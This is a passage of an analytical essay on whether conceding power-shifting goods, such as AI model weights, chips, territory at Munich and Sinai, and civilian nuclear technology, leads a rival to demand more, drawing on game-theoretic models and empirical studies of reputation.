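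How much a party concedes by giving a rival model weights depends on what the rival can already download. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the best open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at only several months. A model no better than the open ones would add little to a rival's power, and it probably would not satisfy a rival that wanted a frontier model.

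Chips give the supplier some continuing leverage because a rival that wants to keep up will need newer ones. But cutting off shipments works slowly, since the rival can keep using the chips it already has. Chips and model weights also make each other more useful, so a supplier that judges each transfer separately may underestimate their combined effect on the rival's odds.

Hosted access is most like the factory that the expert keeps. The provider can end it at any time, and schemes to share AI's benefits through revocable access rely on this. However, a rival can still gain capability from hosted access by training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The provider's leverage depends on how much worse off the rival would be if it lost access and had only the distilled model and its own models.

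## Judging whether the receiver will demand more

A giver that can cut off the receiver's access keeps some leverage, but givers would usually prefer a receiver that stops demanding more on its own. A concession may lead to new demands because it has made the receiver stronger, because the receiver or an onlooker has learned that the giver yields under pressure, or because the new division has become the starting point for the next negotiation. Only the first reason requires the conceded good to shift power. A state that cedes a barren rock may still gain a reputation for yielding, and the next talks may still start from the new border.

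| Why new demands follow | Who is likely to make them | What might reduce the danger |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver is stronger | The receiver, and anyone to whom it passes the good | Conceding something with less military value, or fortifying what remains |
| Others have learned that the giver yields | The receiver and any state that was watching | Conceding in circumstances that plainly differ from those of later disputes |
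| The new division is the starting point | The receiver, in later talks about the same good | A costly commitment to the new line |

Fearon's model of repeated concessions covers only the strength that concessions add, because its states know each other's motives from the start. It also assumes that both states always want more of the good. Real claimants may have limited aims and be satisfied with part of the good even if they could take more. Such a receiver has little use for its extra strength, at least in the dispute at hand.

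### Conceding in steps to learn what the rival wants

*Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell 1996) models a declining state that does not know how much a rising state wants. The declining state prefers to satisfy the rising state if its aims are limited, but to fight it soon if they are unlimited, because the declining state's odds are getting worse. Standing firm early would let the declining state fight from a stronger position but would increase the risk of an unnecessary war. In equilibrium, it generally makes a series of concessions.

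A simplified example shows why. Suppose the giver holds all of a good worth 1 per period. It would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would destroy a fifth of the good's value, so war now is worth 0.48 to the giver. The giver thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the receiver wants only 0.2 of the good, a 20 percent chance that it wants 0.4, and a 30 percent chance that it wants everything. Each 0.2 of the good that the giver hands over lowers its probability of winning by 0.1.

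If the giver yields one slice and the rival demands no more, the giver keeps 0.80. If the rival makes a second demand, the chance that it wants everything rises from 30 to 60 percent. A patient giver could then fight a war worth 0.40 to it. If it yields again instead, it keeps 0.60 if the rival stops and faces a war worth 0.32 if the rival doesn't. Yielding is worth about 0.43 on average, which is more than 0.40, so the giver yields. A third demand shows that the rival wants everything, and the giver fights.

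At the start, this policy is worth about 0.62 on average, well above the 0.48 from fighting immediately. But three times in ten it leads to a war that the giver has a 0.4 chance of winning, instead of 0.6. Such a war would not by itself show that the policy was a mistake.

The case for conceding also depends on how much the good changes the giver's chance of winning. Suppose the receiver wants either 0.2 of the good or all of it. If conceding the first 0.2 lowers the giver's chance of winning to 0.5, the giver should concede if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the receiver wants only 0.2. If the concession lowers the giver's chance of winning to 0.3, that threshold rises to 43 percent. If the concession doesn't affect the chance of winning, a patient giver loses almost nothing by making it.

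The giver in this example fights because it has learned enough about its rival. Powell thinks something like this happened in 1939, when Britain became more confident that it faced a government it was unwilling to satisfy.

But the example makes it too easy to learn a rival's aims. A rival with unlimited aims may wait before its next demand, either to look satisfied or to turn its gains into strength, so a year without new demands after a concession is weak evidence that a rival's aims are limited.

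### Yielding to one challenger to deter another

In Powell's model, the giver faces a single rival, so it doesn't have to consider how a concession would affect its reputation with others. With several rivals, yielding to one may encourage the rest to make demands. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a chain store fights a price war in one town to deter competitors in others. *Rational Appeasement* (Treisman, 2004) showed that this reasoning can reverse when fighting uses up the resources that later threats depend on.

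In his model, two challengers decide in turn whether to defy a central state. Each dispute is over a stake worth t, and a fight lowers each side's payoff by k. A strong state wins the stake if it fights, while a weak one wins nothing, and only the state knows whether it is strong. After one fight, even a strong state would win only t/α from a second, where α is greater than 1.

Suppose t = 1.5, k = 1 and the chance that the state is strong is 0.75. If fighting used up nothing, a state that fought the first challenger could still deter the second. The second challenger would lose 1.5 by giving in and an average of 0.75 × (1.5 + 1) = 1.875 by defying the state. Even a weak state would gain by fighting the first challenger to look strong, since it would lose 1 in the fight and then collect 1.5 from the second challenger.

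Now suppose that the first fight halves the gain from a second, so α = 2. A second fight would win 0.75 and cost 1, so the state cannot credibly threaten it, and the second challenger defies the state. A strong state that fights the first challenger therefore ends up with 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If it yields to the first challenger, its threat against the second remains credible, and it ends up with 1.5. Yielding does not signal weakness, because even a strong state would yield. With these numbers, fighting to build a reputation stops working once α exceeds 1.5.

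More generally, if π is the chance that the state is strong, yielding to one challenger can deter the other only when t lies between k and the smaller of 2αk and kπ/(1 − π). In the example, t must lie between 1 and 3. In a version where the state chooses how much to demand, Treisman also finds that a more warlike future challenger strengthens the case for yielding now, because even a strong state would do better to save its forces for that challenger than to show toughness now.

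His examples are Britain and Spain. Between 1895 and 1902, Britain backed down before the United States over the Venezuelan border, a Central American canal and the boundary of Alaska. France either did not see this as weakness or did not act on it, and retreated when Britain mobilized its navy against it over Fashoda in Sudan in 1898. Spain, by contrast, fought repeatedly after 1618 to protect its prestige. War in Italy drained money from the Spanish army in the Netherlands, and that army's funding fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30. The Dutch responded with more attacks and captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628.

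Treisman does not present these cases as tests. In his model, the first challenger gains a benefit but no military strength, and never returns, so the model leaves out the main danger of a power-shifting good. A giver that yields such a good to save its forces for a second rival may need them against the first. The canal did have military value, since it would let American warships move between the oceans, and Britain conceded it without facing a series of larger American demands. But Britain had little prospect of winning a war in that region anyway, so the canal may have changed Britain's position less than it seems.

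### When an agreement becomes a precedent

A concession can invite further demands even if it doesn't change either side's strength or reveal anything about either side's resolve. Pei's model isolates this effect. In each period, two players can stay flexible or pay a small cost to commit to demanding at least half the surplus. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last agreed division. If their demands are incompatible, they lose that period's surplus, but the last agreed division remains the precedent.

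Suppose that division is even, δ is 0.9 and one player commits to 0.7. If the other gives in, it loses 0.2 in every later period in which neither tries to change the new division, which could add up to 1.8. If it insists on half, it loses the 0.3 it could have had this period, plus the cost of committing, but preserves the even split. It may therefore refuse a demand that it would accept if the agreement set no precedent.

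In Pei's equilibria, demands stay moderate because each player usually commits to demanding half instead of relying on the existing division. A player that stays flexible avoids the small loss that comes with committing, but tempts the other to claim everything. A giver might conclude that, as soon as it concedes, it should back the line it means to hold with a step that requires some sacrifice, such as deploying troops or making a public pledge. The model doesn't include military odds, so it can't be used to judge how well the line would hold against a stronger receiver.

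### Do states that yield face more demands?

*The Credibility of Power* (Press, 2004) examines German decisions during the crises of the 1930s. The Germans took British and French threats seriously while the Allies had the stronger forces, and stopped doing so once Germany gained the military advantage. They did not base these judgments on the Allies' record of keeping or breaking commitments. Press argues that leaders in a crisis generally look at present stakes and forces, not at an adversary's past.

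Although this suggests that yielding does little harm to a reputation, it also implies that conceding a power-shifting good is risky. If rivals watch the military balance, a concession that changes the balance is especially likely to bring another demand.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that researchers who study crises look for the effects of reputation too late, because leaders have already used an opponent's past conduct to estimate what it cares about before a crisis begins. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister pointed to British conduct over Suez and Rhodesia. Someone who studied only the weeks after the invasion would find no direct evidence of this reasoning.

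They therefore tested whether states that yield face more new disputes, using data on 2,332 militarized incidents between 1816 and 2001. A state that yielded without using force received a score of 1 for the following year, and the score fell by 0.1 each year after that. With controls for national capabilities, distance, alliances, regime type and past involvement in disputes, a state that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. Two states rarely have a militarized dispute in any given year, so the risk is low even when it doubles.

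Another result from Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo helps to separate learning from added strength. When they left out the state that had won the concession, yielding still raised the chance of a challenge from other states by about 60 percent. Those states had received nothing, so gains in their strength cannot explain the increase, although the concession may have weakened the giver against everyone.

The effect was far larger for territory. A state that had backed down in a territorial dispute the year before was more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Added strength could explain part of this, because the control for national capabilities would not capture the advantage a neighbor gets from holding a valuable ridge. But Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found much the same pattern in disputes over regimes, which are not about land, so rivals probably also learn what a state will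 and won't fight for.

A reply in War on the Rocks questions whether these tests measure a reputation for resolve. It notes that Saddam Hussein believed American threats and resisted anyway, but that example concerns whether credible threats succeed, not whether yielding attracts new challengers.

In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had people play a laboratory game in which a defender faced a series of possible challengers. Players who had seen the defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge than those who had not. Backing down did not change anyone's military position, so this is good evidence that people learn from concessions, though students playing for small sums may not behave like governments.

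Separatist disputes provide another partial separation, because the next demand often comes from a different ethnic group. In *Building Reputation*, Walter (2006) examined separatist movements between 1956 and 2002 and found that governments were significantly less likely to accommodate a challenge when the country had many ethnic groups and when the land that might later come into dispute was valuable. In *Reputation and Civil War*, Walter interprets Indonesia's wars in East Timor and Aceh as warnings to other minorities. Consistent with this view, data from 1940 to 2000 show that ethnic groups were more likely to seek self-determination if the government had given in to an earlier group.

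Later work has weakened the case that governments fight early separatists to deter later ones. A dataset that covers 1945 to 2012 and corrects selection bias in earlier lists of movements does not support it. In response to such doubts, *Ethnic Dominoes*, by Bormann and Savun, narrows the theory to concessions that a government makes after fighting. This is plausible, because a government that gives autonomy to a peaceful movement may simply agree with it.

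Targets of threats behave as if they fear further demands. *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser, 2018) examines more than 200 coercive threats and finds that they succeeded more often when the coercer was constrained from making future challenges. Sechser explains this by reputation, but a target that worried only about strengthening the coercer would behave the same way. His earlier article *Goliath's Curse* argues that strong states' threats often fail because they misjudge how much giving in would hurt a target's reputation. A smaller demand or a side payment could make up for that loss.

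The best evidence on whether stronger claimants want more comes from maps of territorial disputes between 1947 and 2000. The size of a state's claim was only weakly related to the relative power of the two sides, and did not change even after dramatic shifts in power. If most claimants were like Fearon's states, their claims should have grown with their strength. Limited aims would explain the pattern, since a state that wants only a particular piece of territory has no reason to claim more when it becomes stronger.

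This is encouraging for a giver, but the maps cover shifts in power from any cause, not just from concessions. A stronger claimant might also press an old claim harder without enlarging it. States in this period rarely tried to absorb a whole neighbor, so the data may be a poor guide to how such a state would behave.

### Why the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases. Press studied crises already under way, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted how often disputes began, so both could be right. A state that yields may also have unusually aggressive neighbors that would have challenged it again anyway, which would make concessions look more dangerous than they are. Concessions could also look safer than they are, because governments tend to refuse the ones they expect to bring more demands, and researchers then never observe what would have followed.

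The comparison group also matters. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, objected that earlier statistical studies grouped states that had bargained well in the past with states that had no past dispute, which he thought biased the studies toward finding an effect of reputation.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as yielding. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left out compromises and stalemates because an observer could see them as either yielding or standing firm, so their result applies to outright capitulation. A negotiated exchange, in which the giver gets something back, might have a much smaller effect.

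Hardly any of these studies measure whether the concession had military value. They record whether a state yielded, and sometimes over what kind of issue, but not how much the concession changed the odds of winning a war. The large effect for territory combines cases of worthless and strategic land. This literature has no estimate of how much more dangerous it is to concede a good that shifts power than a harmless one.

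Military value could also explain some refusals that look like reputation-building. In the 1980s and 1990s, India treated separatists in Kashmir more harshly than those in Assam. Concern for its reputation should have made India tough on both, but losing Kashmir would have changed its military position against Pakistan.

### Signs of a limited claim

In *Accommodation*, published by the advocacy group Defense Priorities, Graefrath (2026) recommends concessions when an issue is vital to the adversary but of limited strategic importance to the giver, and there is good reason to think the adversary's aims are limited. He believes China's ambitions are unlikely to extend beyond Taiwan. Even if he is right, his argument also depends on how much Taiwan would add to Chinese military power.

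A claimant's own description of its aims is weak evidence of what it wants. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) distinguishes attempts to show that two states' goals are compatible from the exaggeration typical of coercive bargaining. A claimant seeking a concession has reason to do both, presenting itself as ready to fight for this good and uninterested in the next one, whether or not that is true.

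A small demand is also weak evidence that a state's aims are limited. As Sechser explains in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, coercers want the largest concession they can get without a war, and larger demands carry a greater risk of war. A cautious state with unlimited aims may therefore ask for no more than one with limited aims would.

The history of the claim is more informative. A claimant with unlimited aims would probably have enlarged its claim as it became much stronger, so one that has not is less likely to have such aims. It is also reassuring if the claim has a natural end, such as a former border, and if the claimant has left earlier targets alone after they complied. Its treatment of earlier targets matters most when the claimant is powerful, because the strength that makes its threats believable also makes its promises of restraint harder to believe.

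The giver can also offer the good without its military value, for instance land on which neither side may station troops. This gives a claimant nearly everything it wants if it values the land itself, but little if it wants a base for its next demand. Suppose 80 percent of limited claimants and 30 percent of unlimited ones would accept, and the giver initially thinks the two types are equally likely. An acceptance then raises the chance of limited aims to 73 percent, and a refusal lowers it to 22 percent. In the earlier example, a 22 percent chance was just enough to justify conceding a slice that lowered the giver's odds to 0.5, but not one that lowered them to 0.3.

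Refusal is ambiguous, however, because a claimant may want military value for defense. For example, the Finnish territory that Stalin wanted in 1939 affected the security of Leningrad. A state worried about its second city would have wanted to fortify that land, and so would a state planning to advance. Evidence about the next target may help more. A claimant that dismantles the bases or withdraws the troops it would need for a further advance gives up something that a claimant with unlimited aims would want to keep.

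A state that makes offers to learn about a rival also reveals something about itself. In the model in Trager's *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, a compromise offer makes the rival think the state would concede even more. States make such offers anyway, and this signaling often reduces the chance of conflict.

Aims can also change after the concession. Treisman describes an argument by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that some states want conquest less as they become better off, in which case a concession makes them less inclined to demand more. But a new government may want more than the one that made the deal, and it would inherit whatever military strength the concession provided. Even a giver that is confident about the present government's aims therefore has to consider what a successor could do with the good.

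## Conceding territory: Munich in 1938 and Sinai in the 1970s

In September 1938, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take Czechoslovakia's fortified borderland, and within a year they were at war with Germany. Israel returned the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt in stages between 1974 and 1982, and the two countries have not fought a war since. Both territories had clear military value, so something else must explain the different outcomes.

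### What Germany gained

The Munich Agreement gave Germany the Sudetenland, a border region where about three million ethnic Germans lived. Germany occupied the region from 1 to 10 October, according to Binar's study of the Czechoslovak army during the crisis. Czechoslovakia lost its border fortifications and much of its industrial base, including 66 percent of its coal and 70 percent of its iron and steel, according to History.com's *Nazis take Czechoslovakia*.

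The fortifications were incomplete. In February 1939 the Wanganui Chronicle (1939), a New Zealand newspaper, printed German accounts that praised the fortifications' design but described the whole system as unfinished and partly unarmed. The Germans had some reason to belittle a line they had never had to attack. The historian Williamson Murray (2014) considers Czechoslovakia, with its mountains and modern equipment, far more defensible than Poland was a year later.

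Czechoslovakia could have fielded 19 active and 11 reserve divisions against 37 active German ones, according to HistoryNet. After Munich, Germany never had to fight them. It occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939 and took 1,502 aircraft, 469 tanks, 43,000 machine guns and about a million rifles. In theory these could have armed 30 divisions, but Germany sold much of the equipment abroad, and Murray estimates that about 10 divisions got some or all of their weapons from the seizure. Three of the ten armored divisions that invaded France in 1940 used Czech tanks. Germany also gained the Škoda arms works, which was still producing weapons for it in 1945.

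Most of these gains came in March, and nobody had conceded them at Munich. But the territory transferred at Munich made the March seizure easy, because without it Czechoslovakia could no longer defend itself. Losing the borderland caused an abrupt drop in Prague's power, like the loss of a riverbank in Fearon's example. Britain and France lost less power, since they lost a potential ally but kept their own forces.

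Unlike the conceding state in Fearon's model, Britain and France gave away another country's land at Munich. The immediate loss fell on Czechoslovakia, which may have led the British and French governments to underestimate how much the concession would hurt their own countries.

### Whether the delay was worth it

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, argue that Britain made concessions mainly to gain time to rearm. In their account, British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual war. These leaders believed the military balance had shifted toward Germany by 1936 and that British rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade.

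Conceding territory can make sense even if the state that receives it is certain to demand more. Suppose Britain had a 0.50 chance of winning a war in 1938, and a year of British rearmament would add 0.15 while German rearmament would subtract 0.05. If war was coming anyway, a patient Britain should have waited as long as conceding the land lowered its chance by less than 0.10. If the concession lowered it by 0.20, Britain would have entered the later war with a chance of only 0.40.

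Murray thinks the delay did more harm than good. In 1938 Germany had only three armored divisions, all with light tanks. Barely half of its combat aircraft were ready to fly, and its bombers could do little damage to Britain from bases in Germany. Its economy was close to a crisis, with oil stocks almost exhausted. In January 1939 Hitler cut the armed forces' steel allocation by 30 percent and their aluminum by 47 percent. The Czech stockpiles and foreign exchange that Germany seized two months later helped it keep rearming.

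Britain, meanwhile, increased defense spending only slightly in the six months after Munich. The cabinet ordered more fighters by extending a two-year contract to three years, without speeding up production. Britain still had more fighters by 1940 because production continued, but Murray argues that it needed them less in 1938, before Germany had captured airfields near the Channel.

Murray's evidence also raises doubts about whether Britain's motive was to buy time to rearm. He reports that Horace Wilson, one of Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain's chief advisers, urged Chamberlain to leave defense policy unchanged so as not to provoke Germany. This suggests that some people around Chamberlain hoped the peace would last. It does not refute Ripsman and Levy, whose argument covers British policy across the 1930s. Other scholars debated that argument with them in Barros, Imlay and colleagues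 (2009), *Correspondence*.

The most important comparison was between fighting in 1938 and fighting a year later without Czechoslovakia. Oliver Stanley, the president of the Board of Trade, asked about this so late that the chiefs of staff never completed a study and the cabinet never discussed the question.

HistoryNet goes further than Murray and predicts that Germany would have lost quickly in 1938 if Britain and France had launched a full-scale attack. But Murray expects that the French would have made few moves into Germany. A long war of attrition seems more plausible, and HistoryNet expects that Germany would have lost that too.

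A delay that weakens the side making the concession can still be reasonable if it might prevent the war altogether. Suppose the stakes are worth 1 and war would destroy a fifth of that value. If Britain's chance of winning is 50 percent now and 40 percent later, fighting is worth 0.40 now and 0.32 later. If a lasting peace would be worth 0.70, Britain should concede if it thinks the chance of such a peace is above about 21 percent.

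Fear of bombing also made peace look more attractive. Jeffrey Record (2005), in *Appeasement Reconsidered*, lists dread of air attack and misjudgment of the German air threat among the pressures on British and French leaders. If Murray is right about the weakness of the German air force in 1938, British leaders overestimated how destructive an immediate war would be.

### What Britain learned about Hitler

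In a speech on 26 September 1938, Hitler promised that Germany would have no more territorial problems in Europe once the Sudetenland question was settled, according to an extract from the Nuremberg judgment on the history site PHDN. His territorial claim seemed limited because he based it on the German nationality of the people living there. That argument could not justify Germany's occupation of Prague in March 1939. In a Reichstag speech on 28 April 1939, Hitler denied that the Munich Agreement could be regarded as final.

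Powell argues that Britain fought once it knew more about Hitler, and his evidence includes what British officials wrote at the time. After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, thought the Sudetenland might be only a first step eastward but warned against rushing to conclusions. By late August 1939, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, saw no way to accommodate Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the east.

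Germany may still have misjudged Britain. On 25 August 1939 Hitler ordered an attack on Poland for the next day, then canceled it less than four hours later, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. Powell doubts that Hitler would have forced the Polish crisis that spring if he had known that Britain would stand firm.

But Powell thinks this explains the timing of the war better than the war itself. In 1937 Hitler told his commanders that Germany's military strength relative to other powers would peak in 1943–45, and that he would act by then at the latest. In the summer of 1940 he attacked Britain because it was standing firm. That attack is weaker evidence than it looks, because Germany had already defeated France, and Hitler's willingness to fight an isolated Britain doesn't show what he would have risked earlier. Powell acknowledges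 that the evidence from before that summer fits either explanation.

The crisis over Poland also bears on whether yielding damages a state's reputation. According to Powell, Hitler expected Britain to back down over Poland because it had accepted the occupation of Czechoslovakia. Press concludes instead that German leaders were responding to the military balance. This case can't settle the disagreement because the concession both weakened the Allies and gave Hitler a reason to doubt their resolve.

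Record argues that Hitler could not be appeased or deterred, because he wanted to overthrow the European balance of power and knew this required war. If so, the Allies could choose only when to fight, and Murray's comparison of the two dates is the right test. But Record warns against judging the leaders of 1938 by what became clear later, and thinks most aggressor states have limited territorial aims.

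### How Israel returned Sinai

Israel captured Sinai from Egypt in 1967. The peninsula is mostly desert and about 200 kilometers wide between the Suez Canal and the Israeli border. In October 1973 Egypt attacked across the canal. By the ceasefire, Israeli troops had crossed the canal the other way and surrounded an Egyptian army, so both sides had exposed forces that they wanted to disentangle. Israel then withdrew in four main steps.

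| Step | What Israel gave up | What limited the military effect |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement agreement, January 1974 | Its foothold west of the canal and a strip on the east bank | A United Nations buffer zone; no more than 7,000 Egyptian troops and 30 tanks east of the canal, with matching limits on nearby Israeli forces |
| Second agreement, September 1975 | The Mitla and Gidi passes and the Abu Rudeis oil fields | A wider buffer zone; early-warning stations; no more than 8,000 troops and 75 tanks in each side's limited-force zone |
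| First withdrawal under the March 1979 treaty, completed in January 1980 | Land that brought Egypt's share to about two-thirds of the peninsula | A temporary buffer zone while Israel held the rest |
| Final withdrawal, April 1982 | The remaining land, with its air bases and settlements | Permanent limits on forces and a multinational observer force |

The passes were the most dangerous part of this transfer, because armies need them to cross the mountains of western Sinai. Handing them from one army to the other could have caused the kind of jump in bargaining power that Fearon describes. The 1975 agreement instead placed them in the buffer zone. Egypt and Israel each kept one surveillance station there, and American civilians ran three smaller watch stations, supported by electronic sensors. This monitoring would have given either army warning if the other tried to seize the passes.

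The 1979 treaty used distance for the same purpose. It allows Egypt up to 22,000 troops and 230 tanks in the zone nearest the canal. The middle zone can have up to 4,000 lightly armed border troops, and the zone along the Israeli frontier has only civil police and the observers. Israel accepted limits in a narrow strip on its own side. An Egyptian armored attack would first have to cross most of the desert, giving Israel time to call up the reservists its army depends on.

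Egypt recovered the land, the oil and its sovereignty, but not the full military advantage of holding the peninsula. A small country without that much space could not have separated control of the land from its military advantage so easily. The warning time also reduced the advantage of striking first.

The timing of the withdrawal gave Israel some leverage. The two countries exchanged ambassadors in February 1980, when Israel still held about a third of Sinai and could have kept it if Egypt had broken its promises. That leverage ended with the final withdrawal, so it cannot explain why peace has lasted since then. Egypt marked the 44th anniversary of Sinai's return in April 2026, according to The Middle East Observer's *El-Sisi Reaffirms Sovereignty and Peace in Sinai Liberation Anniversary Address* (2026).

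American money may be part of the explanation. In 1979 the United States promised Israel $800 million to replace its Sinai air bases with new ones in the Negev desert, and offered Egypt $1.5 billion in military loans. Egypt has received military aid every year since, about $1.3 billion a year for most of that period. This aid resembles the continuous tribute in Schwarz and Sonin's model, except that a third party pays it. Egypt would risk losing the aid if it attacked Israel, but the aid also strengthens its army.

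### The Sinai limits in 2025 and 2026

Egypt and Israel can agree to exceptions to their treaty's limits on forces in Sinai, and for years Israel has accepted extra Egyptian troops there to fight Islamist insurgents. This flexibility has helped both governments, but it makes a breach harder to recognize. In September 2025, Israeli officials complained to Washington that Egypt had extended runways in Sinai and built underground sites that might hold missiles. Egypt replied that it had coordinated its deployments with the other parties to the treaty.

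The dispute continued in 2026. *The Satellites Don't Lie* (Glickman, 2026), published in Hebrew in August, described new satellite images of underground military sites in Sinai, under a headline that asked whether Egypt was breaching the treaty. *The iron tracks of Sinai* (Ayoub, 2026), an opinion article, called for Israel to scrutinize a 500-kilometer Egyptian railway project as a potential military supply route. Even without adding soldiers or tanks, a railway that let Egypt move them across the desert faster would reduce the warning time that the limits were meant to protect.

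Egypt has its own complaints. *Israeli bases on the edge of Sinai* (2026), an Arabic article in the newspaper Al-Manar, describes a new Israeli base of about 110 by 85 meters on the ruins of a Palestinian village beside the Egyptian border at Rafah. It treats the base as a test for Egyptian national security.

In October, Israel's finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, warned that if Egypt attacked, "there will be no Sinai," and said that if Israel captured the peninsula again, it should not return it (Ben Ari, 2026, *'If they attack, there will be no Sinai'*). President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi answered that Egypt had no territorial ambitions and called the 1979 treaty the sole framework for relations between the two countries (Al-Monitor, 2026, *Sisi says Egypt has no 'territorial ambitions' after Israel's Smotrich threatens Sinai*).

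Smotrich's threat suggests an unusual feature of this concession, which is that the returned land gives Egypt a reason to avoid war. Israel conquered Sinai in 1956 and 1967, so Egypt has to consider that it might lose the peninsula again. But the same threat also gives Egypt a reason to strengthen its defenses there, which Israel may mistake for preparations to attack.

Aid may not deter small breaches very well. Al-Monitor reported in October that the United States had cited the war with Iran when it waived a human-rights condition on Egypt's military aid. If Washington needs Egypt for other reasons, it may hesitate to cut the aid over runways or tunnels, though it would hesitate less over an attack on Israel.

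### The same tests applied to both cases

| Test | Munich | Sinai |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the jump | Very large for Czechoslovakia; smaller but serious for Britain and France | Potentially large at the passes, but limits on forces reduced it |
| Slicing | One transfer in ten days, then seizure of the rest within six months | Four withdrawals over eight years |
| Reversibility | Only by defeating a Germany that the transfer had strengthened | Only by war, but in terrain where Israel had won before |
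| The receiver's aims | Far beyond the stated claim | No wider claim after the return of the old territory |
| Outside enforcement | The promise of a guarantee for what was left of Czechoslovakia, which nobody enforced | American aid and observers whom both sides accepted |

These tests leave out how each concession affected alliances, which may have mattered as much as anything they cover. Britain and France lost a potential ally by conceding, while Israel removed its strongest enemy from the Arab coalition. Giving up Sinai may therefore have improved Israel's overall military position, even though the land had helped protect it. An official who considers only the conceded good would miss this effect.

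The cases do rule out some simple explanations. Hitler and Egypt both made written promises, so a written promise was not the decisive difference. The peace in Sinai also did not depend on a single leader's intentions. President Anwar Sadat, who had signed the treaty, was assassinated in October 1981, six months before Israel was due to complete its withdrawal. His successor kept the treaty, and Israel left on schedule.

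It is much harder to tell whether the peace lasted because Egypt's aims were limited or because the arrangements made an attack unattractive. Sadat took a risk for peace by visiting Jerusalem in 1977, and the Arab League suspended Egypt over the treaty. After 1982 Egypt still claimed a small strip of coast at Taba, but it pursued the claim through arbitration and recovered the strip in 1989. A state with such aims might have kept the peace with fewer observers and less aid. But the treaty's limits may also have discouraged later governments from wanting more.

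An earlier withdrawal from Sinai is a better comparison, because the land and the neighbors were the same. Israel left the peninsula in 1957, after its first conquest, and United Nations peacekeepers took up positions there. In May 1967 President Gamal Abdel Nasser ordered the peacekeepers out and moved his army toward the border, and Israel attacked the following month. Distance alone had not secured the peace. The later settlement added a treaty, American aid and permanent limits on forces, and Egypt agreed not to dismiss the observers on its own. But Egypt's aims had also changed, so even this comparison does not show which addition mattered most.

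Observers can report forbidden tanks but cannot stop an armored attack, and their role also depends on the consent of both states. Naharnet's *US reportedly mulling Egypt-like monitoring team for Lebanon* (2026) describes American interest in using a similar force to monitor an agreement between Israel and Lebanon. Libnanews' *Après-FINUL* (2026) cautions that the Sinai model cannot simply be copied, since the force there is based on a peace treaty and a protocol that Egypt and Israel both signed.

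Conceding the Sudetenland would probably have been unsafe even if a treaty had set similar limits. The treaties after the First World War had already barred German forces from the Rhineland, the German region bordering France. Hitler sent troops there in 1936, and neither Britain nor France used force to remove them. A breach of such limits warns the country that gave up the territory, but the limits protect that country only if someone is prepared to act on the breach.

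## Atoms for Peace and the later use of shared nuclear technology

Egypt got Sinai back, but with limits on its military use. The United States had sought similar limits on nuclear technology in the 1950s, when it offered other countries reactors, materials and training for civilian purposes while trying to keep them from building weapons.

President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace in a speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. Governments with nuclear material would give some of it to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. Eisenhower hoped these contributions would shrink the stocks available for bombs, and he thought the United States could spare more than the Soviet Union. His government also wanted to win friends and customers before its rivals did.

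The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'* (Brown, 2012) describes the agency's original purpose as reducing the incentives to pursue nuclear weapons. But governments gave it little nuclear material, and most help went directly from one country to another. In early agreements, the United States typically leased a country up to 6 kilograms of uranium-235, and it also offered up to $350,000 toward the cost of a research reactor.

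These transfers are useful mainly as evidence of what receivers later do with a shared technology. They were not appeasement, since the recipients were mostly friendly or neutral and were not threatening war to get a reactor. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that suppliers mostly used them for strategic ends, such as strengthening ties with fellow democracies, rather than to prevent the spread of weapons.

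### What a weapons program could use

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which in practice means plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and weapons usually need about 90 percent. Plutonium forms inside reactors as they burn uranium, but a country must chemically separate it from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing, before using it in a bomb.

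| Item | Civilian use | Military potential |
|---|---|---|
| Research reactor | Experiments, training and medical isotopes | A large one can make several kilograms of plutonium a year; a small one makes very little |
| Training | Staff for reactors and laboratories | The same people can move to weapons work |
| Heavy water | Lets a reactor run on natural uranium | Frees the owner from imported enriched fuel, and suits plutonium production |
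| Reprocessing knowledge | Recycling used fuel | Separates plutonium for bombs |
| Enriched fuel | Runs reactors | Highly enriched fuel can go into a weapon; low-enriched fuel shortens the work of making weapons-grade uranium |

Uranium, a heavy-water reactor and a reprocessing plant were more dangerous together than separately, because a country that had its own supply of all three could make plutonium without relying on others for fuel. At a conference in Geneva in 1955, governments published reprocessing methods that they had previously kept secret.

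A civilian program can also provide political cover. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, describes the common fear that a government will cite its power reactors to justify buying enrichment or reprocessing plants. The officials who run the program may also come to want a bomb for the sake of their budgets or prestige.

### India's CIRUS reactor and the 1974 test

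In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a 40-megawatt research reactor, later named CIRUS, as development aid. The United States supplied 21 tons of heavy water for it. India promised both governments that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes, but neither obtained the right to send inspectors.

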